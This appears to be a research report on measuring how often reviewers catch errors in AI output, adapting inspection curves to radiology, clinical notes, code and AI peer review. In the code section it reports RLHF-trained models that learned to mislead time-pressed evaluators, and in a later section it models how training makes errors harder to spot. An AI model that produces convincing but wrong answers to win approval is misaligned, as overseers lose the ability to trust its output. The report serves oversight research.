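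| Two residents, emergency radiology reports | Left and right confused | 39% and 28% |
| One of those residents, same reports | Wrong dates, units and similar | 8% |

These rates cannot be ranked because the tasks and errors differ from row to row. For medical reviewers alone, the rates of catching errors range from 8% to 92%.

The residents' results fit the suspicion that severe errors may be hard to see. Confusing left and right changes only one ordinary word, but it could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong kidney. One resident found 39% of these errors and the other found 28%. The intervals are wide (18% to 64% and 11% to 54%), as is the interval for the 8% found for dates and units (1% to 40%). Gertz and colleagues' reports also contained confusions of left and right, but we cannot tell from the overall rate of 80% whether reviewers found those as often as spelling mistakes.

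The twelve radiologists ranged from 42% to 92% on the same kind of task. Some of that spread may be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that reviewers of text vary as little as the five X-ray inspectors appeared to.

Tools that flag possible errors can help people find them. In 75 reviews by clinicians, Bedi and colleagues' software marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out. The clinicians' own detection rose from 50.4% without the software to 60.3% with it, and review time did not increase. Total coverage, including the software's flags, reached 79.0%. Fox and colleagues consider even the unaided 50.4% optimistic, because the clinicians had the source document beside them.

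Some published figures measure overall accuracy rather than catch rates. Fox and colleagues cite accuracies of 81% and 69% for two physicians who judged whether clinical texts contained an error. Accuracy includes both the faulty texts a reviewer flags and the correct texts a reviewer leaves alone. If half of the texts were faulty, a reviewer could reach 69% by catching 48% of the errors and wrongly flagging 10% of the correct texts, or by catching 88% and wrongly flagging 50%.

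### Studies that grade the errors

Plotting a curve requires placing every error on the horizontal axis. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents an automatic method for evaluating radiology reports, shows how unstable that placement can be. The researchers inserted up to seven errors into a report and planned each to be clinically significant. Four board-certified radiologists then marked the errors without seeing the plan, with two reading each report.

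The radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations, meaning findings with no basis, to be insignificant. The share was 83% in the reports with the fewest planted errors and 65% in those with the most.

If an analyst used the planned grades as the size variable, many errors recorded as severe would be ones that practising radiologists considered trivial. A reviewer might also notice a harmless addition and decide not to report it, which would count as a miss. Before the trial, clinicians have to agree on the severity of each error as it appears in the finished text.

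*RadMatch* included reports with no planted errors, which many tests of reviewers lack. In 32 readings of these reports, the radiologists logged three errors in total, none of them significant. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading for reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 for those with three or four, and 4.2 for those with five to seven. These averages rise with the number of planted errors, but they are not catch rates, because a logged error may not be a planted one.

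Other researchers have graded errors by difficulty but measured people's ratings of the AI system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants saw images in which an AI system had overlooked people, some of them much harder to see than others. They rated the system at about 70 even when the people it missed were barely visible, compared with 95 when it missed nobody. These ratings measure how harshly people judge an error they know about, not whether they would have found it.

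None of these studies fits a POD curve to human reviewers, and no published study of people checking AI output appears to do so.

The closest work to a probability-of-detection curve for these tasks is a theoretical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The model uses signal detection theory and assumes that independent sources of evidence add up in the square of d′, the reviewer's sensitivity. In one example, people working alone have a squared d′ of 2.71, or a d′ of about 1.65, and catch 50% of errors at a false-call rate of 5%. An automated checker adds 6.25 to the squared d′, which raises d′ to 2.99 and the catch rate to 91% at the same false-call rate.

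This explains how skill and software could combine, but each calculation covers one specified class of error and does not include error size as a variable. Gan and Gan simulated their values rather than measuring them in people, but they describe how an organization could measure them by planting errors.

### Code and question answering

Researchers can find out whether code is wrong by running it, but checking advice to a patient is harder. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early comparison of human and AI reviewers by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by an AI system. AI critics trained to review code caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

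The critics also found hundreds of errors in examples that human raters had marked as flawless and that had gone into the training data for later systems.

A person's knowledge strongly affects which errors they can catch in software. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a small pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without being told that it contained three planted errors.

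| Planted error | Who found it |
|---|---|
| A contradiction between real-time and batch processing | The programmer, in part |
| An opening for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query | The programmer |
| Surveillance of users with a buried way to opt out | All three |

These results come from only three people, so they are an illustration rather than an estimate, but they show why a single salience score may not be enough. The programmer noticed the database flaw and the psychologists apparently did not, although all three had the same text. Averaging over reviewers with different training would hide this pairing effect, which was tiny in the X-ray trial.

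In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. People had 3 to 10 minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare each judgement with them.

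After the training, the systems were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The miss rate, meaning how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The researchers did not instruct the systems to mislead anyone. However, the evaluators had little time, and a reviewer who could run a full set of tests would be harder to convince.

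Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined task difficulty instead. Questions that people found easy also tended to be easy for the systems. Yet even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions on which they made either no errors or only errors that people could spot. A curve could use question difficulty as its axis, but difficulty is different from the visibility of the error, since a wrong answer to an easy question can be hard to spot if only one digit is wrong.

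### Errors that change under training

A crack's shape depends on the metal and the load, and finding one crack does not make the next less visible. Errors in AI output, however, depend partly on training. If people's approval guides that training, an error they miss can earn the same reward as a correct answer.

This effect can occur without the system intending it. Suppose a model makes equally severe errors, half of them obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of error more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers miss it.

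| | Conspicuous errors | Subtle errors | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 6% | 94% | 24% |

The reviewers are as good as they were at the start, and the errors are just as harmful. The catch rate at that severity has halved, so a curve plotted against severity is lower at that point. A curve plotted against salience is unchanged, but the errors now lie further to the left on it because they are less salient.

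The numbers are invented. Real training is less tidy and may also reduce the total number of errors. But the example shows why salience would be the more stable axis, as long as people can still grade it. If a system learns a new way of sounding well supported, such as adding a confident explanation to a wrong figure, a grading scheme written for the old errors may overestimate how visible the new ones are.

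Errors can become less visible even without training for approval. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares misspellings with invented facts. A model trained to predict text can learn correct spelling from good data, but it may still make up a person's date of birth if the data doesn't include it. Better training could therefore remove the errors any reader would notice and leave false details in fluent sentences.

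Training could also make errors easier to catch. The same paper argues that evaluations can be designed to encourage reliability, which would include giving a model credit for answering "I don't know". If a drafted report marked its uncertain figures, reviewers would know where to look, and errors of the same severity would be easier to find. The objection therefore doesn't imply that catch rates must fall with every new model, but it does mean that a curve measured on one model's errors is weak evidence of how often reviewers will catch the next model's.

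### Measuring again after each change

Engineers run another trial when an inspection system changes. An organization could likewise measure its reviewers again when it adopts a new AI model.

This works for much of the problem, but only if the test material changes with the model. Reusing last year's planted errors would show whether the reviewers had changed, but not whether the new model's errors were harder to see. The test needs errors the new model makes, or planted ones that closely resemble them.

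Finding those errors is hard. A miss is counted only if someone knows about the error, and errors subtle enough to escape reviewers may also escape the experts who set the answer key. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 40, and experts know of 70, including those 40, so the measured catch rate is 57% when the true rate is 40%. The new model also makes 100 errors, but reviewers catch 30 and experts know of 50, including those 30, so the measured rate is 60%. Even careful trials would show a small improvement, although reviewers missed ten more errors with the new model.

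This problem largely doesn't arise for programs with thorough tests or questions with known answers, because their errors can be identified without a person noticing them. For patient messages and long reports, experts have to find the errors, and they need more time and more sources than the reviewers get. Even then, the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

The new trial also has to be large enough to detect a change. An organization would need about 360 results for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%, assuming every result came from a different error and was independent of the others. A trial with 20 or 30 errors would often miss a change of that size.

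Reviewers' ability to catch errors can change even if the model stays the same. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Loss of skill is one explanation, though the patients or the doctors' effort may also have differed. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organization with the most informative automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops routine practice and detects only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Testing reviewers only when a new model is released would miss skill lost between releases.

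Re-measurement is hardest to rely on when the reviewers' decisions feed back into training. Each trial measures how often reviewers catch the system's current errors, but the next round of training will change those errors. It may also make the missed ones more common, because approving a wrong answer may help teach the system to produce similar ones. A bridge inspector's mistakes, by contrast, don't affect the other cracks.

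## AI reviewers and papers with graded errors

Most studies of human reviewers lack a scale of errors against which to plot a catch rate. One recent test of AI reviewers has one, so it closely resembles a POD study. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in scientific papers and gave the papers to twelve AI systems that write peer reviews. They also had the systems review unaltered copies to count false calls.

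### A trial with three grades of error

The papers were 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal peer review. All appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the correct version. An AI model proposed each error as a small edit, and a program checked that the altered paper still compiled.

The errors were of four types. A citation error misreports another paper, a numerical error makes numbers within the paper inconsistent, and a mathematical error makes an equation incorrect. The fourth type, general issues, ranges from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the body. Every paper received one error of each type at each level (subtle, clear and blatant). These were divided among three copies of the paper, with four errors in each. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for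 the full set, so the total is 357 errors rather than 360.

Here are three of the numerical errors from the astrophysics papers.

| Level | Original | Altered | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | A ratio of 0.29 to 0.34, in the abstract | 0.29 to 0.35 | The body still has 0.34 |
| Clear | A 200-fold speedup, from about 13 hours to 4 minutes | To 6 minutes | 13 hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes |
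| Blatant | 14 dwarf galaxies, in the abstract | 140 | The body and a table have 14 |

The grades follow rules about the kind of change. Nobody first measured how noticeable each error was to a reader or how much harm it would do, so the levels mix how noticeable an error is with how far it departs from the truth.

Six of the twelve systems were single calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model given either a one-sentence prompt or a prompt of almost 6,000 words. Two more were Claude Code, a programming agent that can run code and fetch papers, with each of the same prompts. Three were reviewers released by other groups. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. They had an interest in its success, but they froze it the day before the astrophysics papers appeared.

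### Does detection rise with severity?

Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that it does for every capable system. The three strongest, Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors. Two public reviewers built on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found fewer than 5% of the blatant ones.

The rise is less regular within each error type. The table averages over ten systems for astrophysics and nine for machine learning, and includes only systems that found more than a few errors.

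| Papers and error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, citations | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Astrophysics, numerics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Astrophysics, mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
| Astrophysics, general issues | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| Machine learning, citations | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Machine learning, numerics | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Machine learning, mathematics | 55% | 59% | 64% |
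| Machine learning, general issues | 71% | 45% | 81% |

A statistical test found a rising trend for citations in the astrophysics papers and for every type except general issues in the machine-learning papers.

The dip in general issues occurred because the subtle errors of that type were typos and similar slips, while the clear ones included mentions of evidence that the paper never presents. In one paper, the added text mentioned "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else. A reviewer can spot a misspelling from the line it is on, but has to know the whole paper to notice that a result is missing. As with the misspelled surname and the wrong dose, the more serious error is harder to see.

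Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, found a much steeper rise with severity, using naturally occurring problems. Wu counted how many of the concerns in human reviews of 20 computer-architecture submissions a panel of ten AI reviewers also raised. The panel raised 96% of the major concerns (139 of 145), 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones.

The severity of these concerns is closer to harm, but the list includes only concerns that a human reviewer noticed, so it would probably omit serious errors that are hard to see. The matching was also generous, because the panel wrote about 94 comments per paper and a comment on a related angle of the same concern counted as a hit. An AI model decided which comments matched and labelled the severity of each concern from the reviewer's text. Wu's result is good evidence that AI reviewers rarely overlook major problems that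 people can see, but weak evidence about the problems people miss.

### The prompt, the model and the type of error

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gap between the best and worst models was 49 points on the astrophysics papers and 53 points on the machine-learning papers. The long prompt narrowed the gaps to 24 and 30 points, mostly by helping the weaker models. Gemini's rate on the astrophysics papers tripled to 37.3%. That gain was at least as large as any rise from subtle to blatant errors in the astrophysics rows above.

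Instructions also helped in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which tested two older open-weight models. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with an added instruction to verify claims. Open-weight models can do better. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), two newer ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found 56% and 45% of the planted errors when they ran inside software that guides the review passage by passage.

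The type of error mattered as much as its level. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 80% of the numerical errors and 18% of the citation errors. A reviewer can catch two conflicting numbers from the paper alone, but may need the cited source to catch a misreported result. Skepthical, which always fetches sources, found 47% of the citation errors. Claude Code could have fetched them but never did, according to its logs, and found at most 27%.

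Fetching sources made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors from memory, and Skepthical found 53%. The models apparently learned that literature better in training. The errors were also easier, since someone familiar with the field could have rejected 14 of the 45 without opening the source, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. How salient an error is to an AI reviewer therefore depends partly on what was in the training data.

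Skepthical's misses also show how a ceiling on detection can arise. It checks at most 13 cited statements per paper, and it missed citation errors mainly because it had not selected the statements containing them. That check could not catch an error in an unselected statement, however blatant the error was.

Other studies rank the types differently. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker built on GPT-5 by planting 90 errors in copies of five papers. The checker found 60% of the errors.

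| Material and reviewer | Found most often | Found least often |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with long prompt | Numerical errors, 80% | Citation errors, 18% |
| Papers from eight fields, GPT-5.5 in review software | Flawed experiments, 85% | Small edits to formulas, 47% |
| Five AI papers, GPT-5 checker | Mathematics and formulas, 67% | Cross-references, 54% |
| AI conference papers, Pixtral-Large (text only) | Invalid statistical claims, 67% | Reversed trends, 0% |

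Mathematics ranks at the bottom of one row and the top of another, partly because the researchers defined the categories differently. Nguyen and colleagues put local edits, such as a flipped sign, in a separate category, while the mathematics category of Bianchi and colleagues also covers faulty derivations. Applying a catch rate for "mathematical errors" from one test to another therefore requires checking what the errors were.

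Some of the planted errors may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. If that sample is typical, even a perfect reviewer would score between 83% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones are errors.

### False calls and neighbouring errors

Zubeldia and colleagues define a system's false-positive rate as the share of its objections to unaltered copies that were clearly wrong. On the astrophysics papers, every system except the two small open-weight reviewers had a rate below 9%. On the machine-learning papers, most rates were below 10%, but those of the three models with the long prompt ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

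This false-positive rate is a share of the reviewer's objections, whereas the false-call rate in signal detection theory is a share of the sound items. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false objections to the machine-learning papers instead of 12, so their authors would have had fewer to deal with. But its objections of all kinds fell from 131 to 69, so its published false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

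A third prompt, of 471 words, raised GPT-5.5's catch rate on the astrophysics papers to 69%, compared with 61% for the long prompt. The false-positive rate, though an imperfect measure, was also higher, at 17% instead of 3%, so some of the extra hits may have come from a looser criterion for reporting errors.

The unaltered copies also contained errors, so someone has to decide whether each objection to a "clean" paper is right. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes in each of 2,500 published AI papers, and when people examined 316 of its flags, they confirmed 83%. In the graded-error trial, AI judges assessed the general objections, and they agreed with one another much less about false positives than about hits. The researchers used the mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the systems being compared, to judge all the mathematical objections,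 which made up half of the false positives.

Each altered copy had four errors, and a blatant one might have drawn attention away from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues could check this because the error levels varied at random from copy to copy. The catch rate for an error was 4.9 points lower when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was clear, with a 95% interval from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. This is not firm evidence of interference, but a loss of almost 12 points remains possible. The trial could not show whether an error is caught at a different rate when it is one of four than when it is alone, because no copy had only one error.

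### Why three levels do not make a curve

The formula for a POD curve requires a number for the size of each flaw. Subtle, clear and blatant are ordered levels with no defined distances between them, so a90 depends on the distances the analyst chooses. For example, the catch rates for citation errors in the machine-learning papers were 22%, 31% and 52%. Fitting a probit curve with the levels at 1, 2 and 3 gives an a90 of about 6. With the levels at 1, 2 and 3.8, the three rates lie almost exactly on a probit curve and a90 is about 8. The data give no reason to prefer either spacing, and there is no rule for writing an error at level 6 or level 8.

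Some errors have a measurable size. For a wrong number, the size could be the ratio of the larger value to the smaller when the wrong and correct values are compared. This ratio is 1.03 for the subtle example in the first table, 1.5 for the clear one and 10 for the blatant one. On a logarithmic scale, the step from clear to blatant is five times the step from subtle to clear. A trial with many ratios between 1.01 and 10 could produce a real curve for numerical errors, provided that the ratio predicts how often reviewers notice them. The method would not work for a reversed conclusion or a missing qualifier, because neither has such a ratio.

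The levels can also be compared only within one type of error. On the astrophysics papers, the systems found 24% of the blatant citation errors and 54% of the subtle numerical ones, so a single axis for all 357 errors would be meaningless, and at least four curves would be needed.

Each of those curves would rest on few errors, since most types have only 45 errors in each field, or 15 per level. A system that finds 10 of 15 has a catch rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 85%. Merging the two fields would double these counts, but different AI models wrote the errors for each field, and the citation results show how much the fields can differ.

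Finally, three AI judges voted on whether each review had caught each planted error. One of the researchers repeated this for a single paper without seeing the votes and agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the researcher's decisions lowered the catch rate for that paper from 34.8% to 31.1%. A bias of that size would matter little when comparing systems, but it would shift a fitted curve.

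The data do allow a table of catch rates by error type and level for each system, with an interval for every entry and a test of whether the rates rise with level. For example, with the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 47% of the subtle numerical errors in the machine-learning papers (interval 25% to 70%) and all 15 of the blatant ones (80% to 100%), which is a clear rise. But even that perfect score doesn't establish a 90% catch rate, which would take 29 out of 29.

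### What a pool of AI reviewers catches

An organization can run several AI reviewers on one document for little money. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. (The 71 partly reflects how hard the test was. Litvak discarded a first set of errors because the models found them too easily.)

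Nguyen and colleagues saw a smaller gain from combining models. Their best model found 71.6% of the errors and all six together found 83.3%, a difference of 11.7 percentage points (interval 8.1 to 15.1).

The next table compares both results with what the pools would have caught if the systems had missed errors independently of one another. The last column is 100% minus the product of the systems' miss rates.

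| Pool | Best single system | All together | All together, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers, eleven systems | 71% | 93% | 99.98% |
| Papers from eight fields, six models | 71.6% | 83.3% | 99.3% |

If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, together they would most likely have caught all 100. As with cracks, some errors are hard for every reviewer to find, and adding reviewers does little to catch them.

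The gain from adding a second reviewer depends on the correlation *r* between the two reviewers' results, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, the share that both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m). On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewers. Two of the six reviewers they compared were pools of three models. The table shows the results of the formula for two reviewers who each miss 30%.

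| Correlation | Both miss | Extra errors the second finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.27 | 15% | 15 |
| 0.54 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

By this measure, the two X-ray inspectors who each missed 10% of cracks and jointly missed 7% had a correlation of 0.67, so these AI reviewers' misses overlapped less than the inspectors' did. The lowest overlap was between systems that work differently. Skepthical missed 9 of the 45 numerical errors and Claude Code with the long prompt missed 4. Their correlation of about 0.04 implies that they had only one miss in common, but with so few misses, one more shared miss would have raised the correlation to 0.23.

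Running the same system again is much less useful. Litvak ran the models three times on each paper, and the repeat runs found no further errors. Giving the same model different instructions may help more. Wu used one model but gave each AI reviewer its own specialty and concerns. Four of these reviewers raised 72% of the concerns human reviewers had raised, and ten raised 85%.

Larger panels also produce more comments to read. When the panel grew from four reviewers to ten, the number of comments per paper that matched no human concern rose from 9 to 29, while the panel picked up only four or five more of the human concerns. Some of the unmatched comments may have been right. In Litvak's test, the eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and nobody checked how many were false. Accepting an objection from any member of a pool works like a looser criterion,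 so one reviewer that objected more readily might have achieved part of the gain.

Wu reduced the amount to read by grouping similar comments and ranking the groups by how serious they were and how many reviewers had raised them. The top ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns that the panel had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. But the extra errors that a pool of reviewers catches are the ones only one reviewer notices, and these will tend to rank low.

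## Omissions in clinical notes: when a serious error leaves nothing to see

The seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. AI scribes, programs that listen to medical consultations and draft the clinical notes, also often leave out something the consultation established. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which such omissions made up 54% to 86% of all the errors people found in the notes. A missing drug allergy can be as dangerous as a wrong dose, but it leaves no wrong word in the note for a reviewer to notice.

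### Notes with a known gap

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes to test whether AI systems can find omissions. One note in each pair is complete, and the other is a copy with a single error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. The main results cover 495 pairs because an earlier experiment had used the consultations behind the other five.

Clinicians' existing notes for the same consultations could not serve as the answer key because an AI audit of 98 of them found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, and an average of 7 to 11. The researchers instead had a model list the facts in each transcript, then used the list to correct the clinician's note. For 27 consultations whose authors had written their own fact lists, the model found 646 of the 650 facts listed.

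Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. A panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. In most of the rejected attempts, the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues graded each omission by severity (critical, supporting or peripheral) and by how much of the removed statement remains in the note (nothing, a fragment, or a full restatement elsewhere). For example, a finding may be gone from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusions.

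### Better at finding what is there

The systems tested were *AI judges*, models that read the transcript and the note and look for problems. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its twin. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

Eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the answer was yes/no or a score out of ten, and whether the judge ran once or eight times. Two of them showed a similar gap when rerun with a Gemini model, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

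All the added and altered content came from an earlier build of the benchmark, so part of the gap could be due to how the researchers made the errors. That is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the published averages imply that the best version scored about 0.68 on omissions from that build and 0.94 on the added and altered content.

Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where they would have no complete version of the note for comparison. On single notes, the best version flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate. The yes/no versions that looked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

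The table gives the best version's scores on omissions.

| Omissions | Pairs | Score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 151 | 0.683 |
| Supporting | 103 | 0.586 |
| Peripheral | 39 | 0.568 |
| Nothing remains | 150 | 0.690 |
| A fragment remains | 86 | 0.607 |
| A restatement remains | 57 | 0.526 |

Detection rises with severity, but the severity grades overlap. More than half of the critical omissions left no related text in the note, compared with about a third of the supporting ones. If detection depended only on the remaining text, the scores for critical, supporting and peripheral omissions would be about 0.64, 0.61 and 0.67. The actual scores fall steadily from critical to peripheral, so severity seems to have some effect of its own, probably because the instructions were to check whether anything *important* was missing.

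#### Whether people have the same weakness

Fox and colleagues suggest that they do not. In the trial of AI-drafted patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but the trial had only four errors, far too few to compare the two kinds. Bedi and colleagues measured catch rates only for omissions, so their results don't allow a comparison either.

The evidence on AI reviewers is stronger, though not entirely consistent. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which AI reviewers caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. They also cite a study of mental-health chatbots that found the opposite pattern, using a measure that depends on how common each error is.

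### Turning a gap into something to check

*AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested language models on missing text more generally, also found that they were poor at detecting it, and worse when fewer pieces were missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, which fits the explanation that a model's attention has nothing to act on where text is absent. A reviewer can't use that remedy, because inserting the placeholders requires already knowing where the gaps are.

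Fox and colleagues tried new wording, other answer formats, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement. These changes mostly raised or lowered detection and false alarms together, as shifting the decision criterion would.

Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. The judge then answers, for each fact, whether the note contains it. On 151 pairs held out from all prompt tuning, this method scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.57 for a plain judge. Most of the gain came from the separate answers, since the plain judge reached only 0.63 when it received a similar list but still gave one overall score.

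This work produced two practical detectors. The first lists and checks the facts in separate steps, and flags a note if any fact graded critical is missing. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. The second uses a single prompt that tells the model to list and check the facts itself, and lets it reason at length. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones.

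Both detectors still miss most omissions, and they catch almost none of those that leave a restatement. The stepwise detector flagged none of the 57 notes with such omissions, and the single prompt flagged four, about as often as it flagged complete notes. The stepwise detector is also weak on added or altered content, where it scored only 0.66, because an invented finding does not make any fact on the list disappear.

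The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the stepwise detector resembles the way they built the benchmark. That resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since a cruder fact-checking recipe with different prompts scored 0.80 on the same held-out pairs. Real notes were harder for the two detectors, which flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no problem, although some of those may have had omissions the audit missed.

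The same omission can be almost invisible under one review procedure and fairly easy to find under another, because salience depends on the procedure as well as on the error and the material.

### What can stand in for crack size

A missing allergy is a severe error but hard to notice, and detection depends mainly on salience rather than on the severity that a risk estimate needs. Severity still has some effect because it influences what a reviewer reports. The single-prompt detector flagged 59% of the notes that lacked a critical fact but only 13% of the other notes with an omission. Differences in the remaining text would explain only about five percentage points of that gap. The stepwise detector has an explicit severity rule. When the researchers also let it flag missing facts of supporting severity, it caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of the complete notes, because sound notes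 often leave such facts out.

Salience is therefore the better choice for the main axis, with severity as a second variable. A hospital can then work out its risk from the salience of its scribe's critical errors and the catch rate at each level of salience. Suppose 60% of the critical errors have low salience and 40% have high salience, and reviewers catch 20% of the low-salience errors and 80% of the high-salience ones. They catch 44% of critical errors overall (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%) and miss 56%. The catch rates should come from critical errors, since reviewers may let minor ones pass on purpose.

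#### The same problem in X-ray inspection

Tight cracks pose the same problem in X-ray inspection as omissions do in clinical notes. According to Xia and colleagues, a change of a few degrees in the X-ray angle can make an easily detected crack show no contrast at all, although it is just as deep and dangerous.

*Modeling the X-Ray Process, and X-ray Flaw Size Parameter for POD Studies* (Koshti, 2013) describes a conflict over what flaw "size" should mean. Engineers who calculate crack growth want it to depend only on the crack's main dimensions, such as length and depth, but detection also depends on the crack's opening, the thickness of the metal, the angle of the beam and the equipment. Koshti proposes a composite size parameter that combines several of these factors and tracks the contrast of the image.

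The simplest version treats the crack as a slot of depth *a* and width *W* in a plate of thickness *t*, with parallel X-rays. Contrast depends on how much of a ray's path lies in empty space. If the rays run straight down the slot, the greatest share is:

a/t

If they arrive at an angle β, large enough that no ray entering at the top reaches the bottom of the slot, it is:

W/(t × tan β)

A slot 1.2 mm deep and 0.02 mm wide in a plate 2.4 mm thick takes up 50% of a ray's path through the plate when the rays run straight down, but only 9.5% when they are tilted by 5 degrees. At that angle the share does not depend on the slot's depth, so a deeper slot would cast a wider shadow but not a stronger one. Koshti's full parameter also accounts for the shadow's width and for blur from the X-ray source.

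Koshti assumes that POD rises with this parameter, and notes that experiments would have to confirm it. The paper includes no detection data.

A composite measure for text could combine how much trace an omitted fact leaves, how far apart two conflicting statements are, and whether the reviewer has the source open. Koshti could use physics to combine the factors for X-rays, but we have no comparable theory of how people read, so the weight of each feature would have to come from data on which errors reviewers catch.

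### Whether graders agree

A variable is useful only if graders apply it consistently. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

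Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the severity of 171 mistakes that a scribe might plausibly make. The models agreed on 66% of them, with a kappa of only 0.18. These figures imply that the models would have agreed on about 59% by chance. Their disagreements were mostly in one direction, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 mistakes that the other graded as supporting.

The researchers then wrote a rubric that classifies a mistake as critical if it would plausibly change what a clinician does or remove a safeguard, supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. Two models using the rubric reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 mistakes. This result isn't directly comparable with the original one because it came from a different pair of models and a larger set of mistakes. A test closer to the original gave 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

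Graders can agree and still be wrong. The rubric raised the share of mistakes that one model graded as critical from 51% to 64%. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study applied the rubric to 12 findings from real notes, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. However, a physician co-author checked ten missing facts that the stepwise detector had graded as critical and at first agreed on only one. After seeing the model's grades and more context, the physician agreed on six.

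Clinicians may also disagree about whether there is an omission. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians mark the important sentences that a summary had left out. Their agreement score was 0.72 for summaries of doctor-patient conversations, meaning about 72% of all marks were on sentences both had chosen, and 0.85 for hospital-stay summaries.

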